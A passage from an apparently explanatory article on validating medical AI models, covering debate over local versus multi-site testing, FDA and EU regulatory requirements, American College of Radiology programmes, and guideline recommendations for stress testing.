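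The practical disagreement between these papers is smaller than their titles suggest. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use, but they want more external studies. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the evidence to the claim. A hospital that builds a model only for itself may need only local tests, while a company that sells one widely should test it at many hospitals. This seems right, because a hospital choosing a model to buy needs results from other hospitals to decide which products to test.

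### What regulators and professional bodies require

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a diagnostic product. Its non-binding guidance recommends testing on data from several sites, reporting results for patient subgroups, and planning for monitoring after sale. A company can also submit a plan that describes future changes to a model and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

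Regulators can authorise a medical AI device without anyone having shown that it benefits patients. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of the devices to registered prospective trials, and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three devices.

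The European Union's medical device rules require companies to show that their software performs reliably for its intended use and to monitor it after sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many diagnostic products. Companies will have to make these systems suitably accurate and robust, and test them against measures and thresholds set in advance. Hospitals will have to monitor how the systems work. The EU has postponed these duties, so they don't apply yet.

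The American College of Radiology, a professional body, runs two voluntary programmes. ARCH-AI recognises radiology departments that follow its recommendations for choosing, testing and monitoring AI. Assess-AI is a registry that helps hospitals track how a product performs and compare that with other sites' results.

None of these rules and programmes prescribes a fixed set of stress tests or requires results from retrained copies of a model. Reporting results by subgroup, as the FDA recommends, is a form of stratified testing, and a company could use stress tests to meet the AI Act's robustness requirement. Some guidelines for researchers are more explicit. Pacholec and colleagues list a stress test among the checks recommended by the international consensus guideline FUTURE-AI and related papers. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for documented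 stress tests, using images with severe metal artefacts or unfamiliar anatomy, before a model moves beyond its silent run. A hospital that wants such results for a commercial product can make them a condition of purchase.
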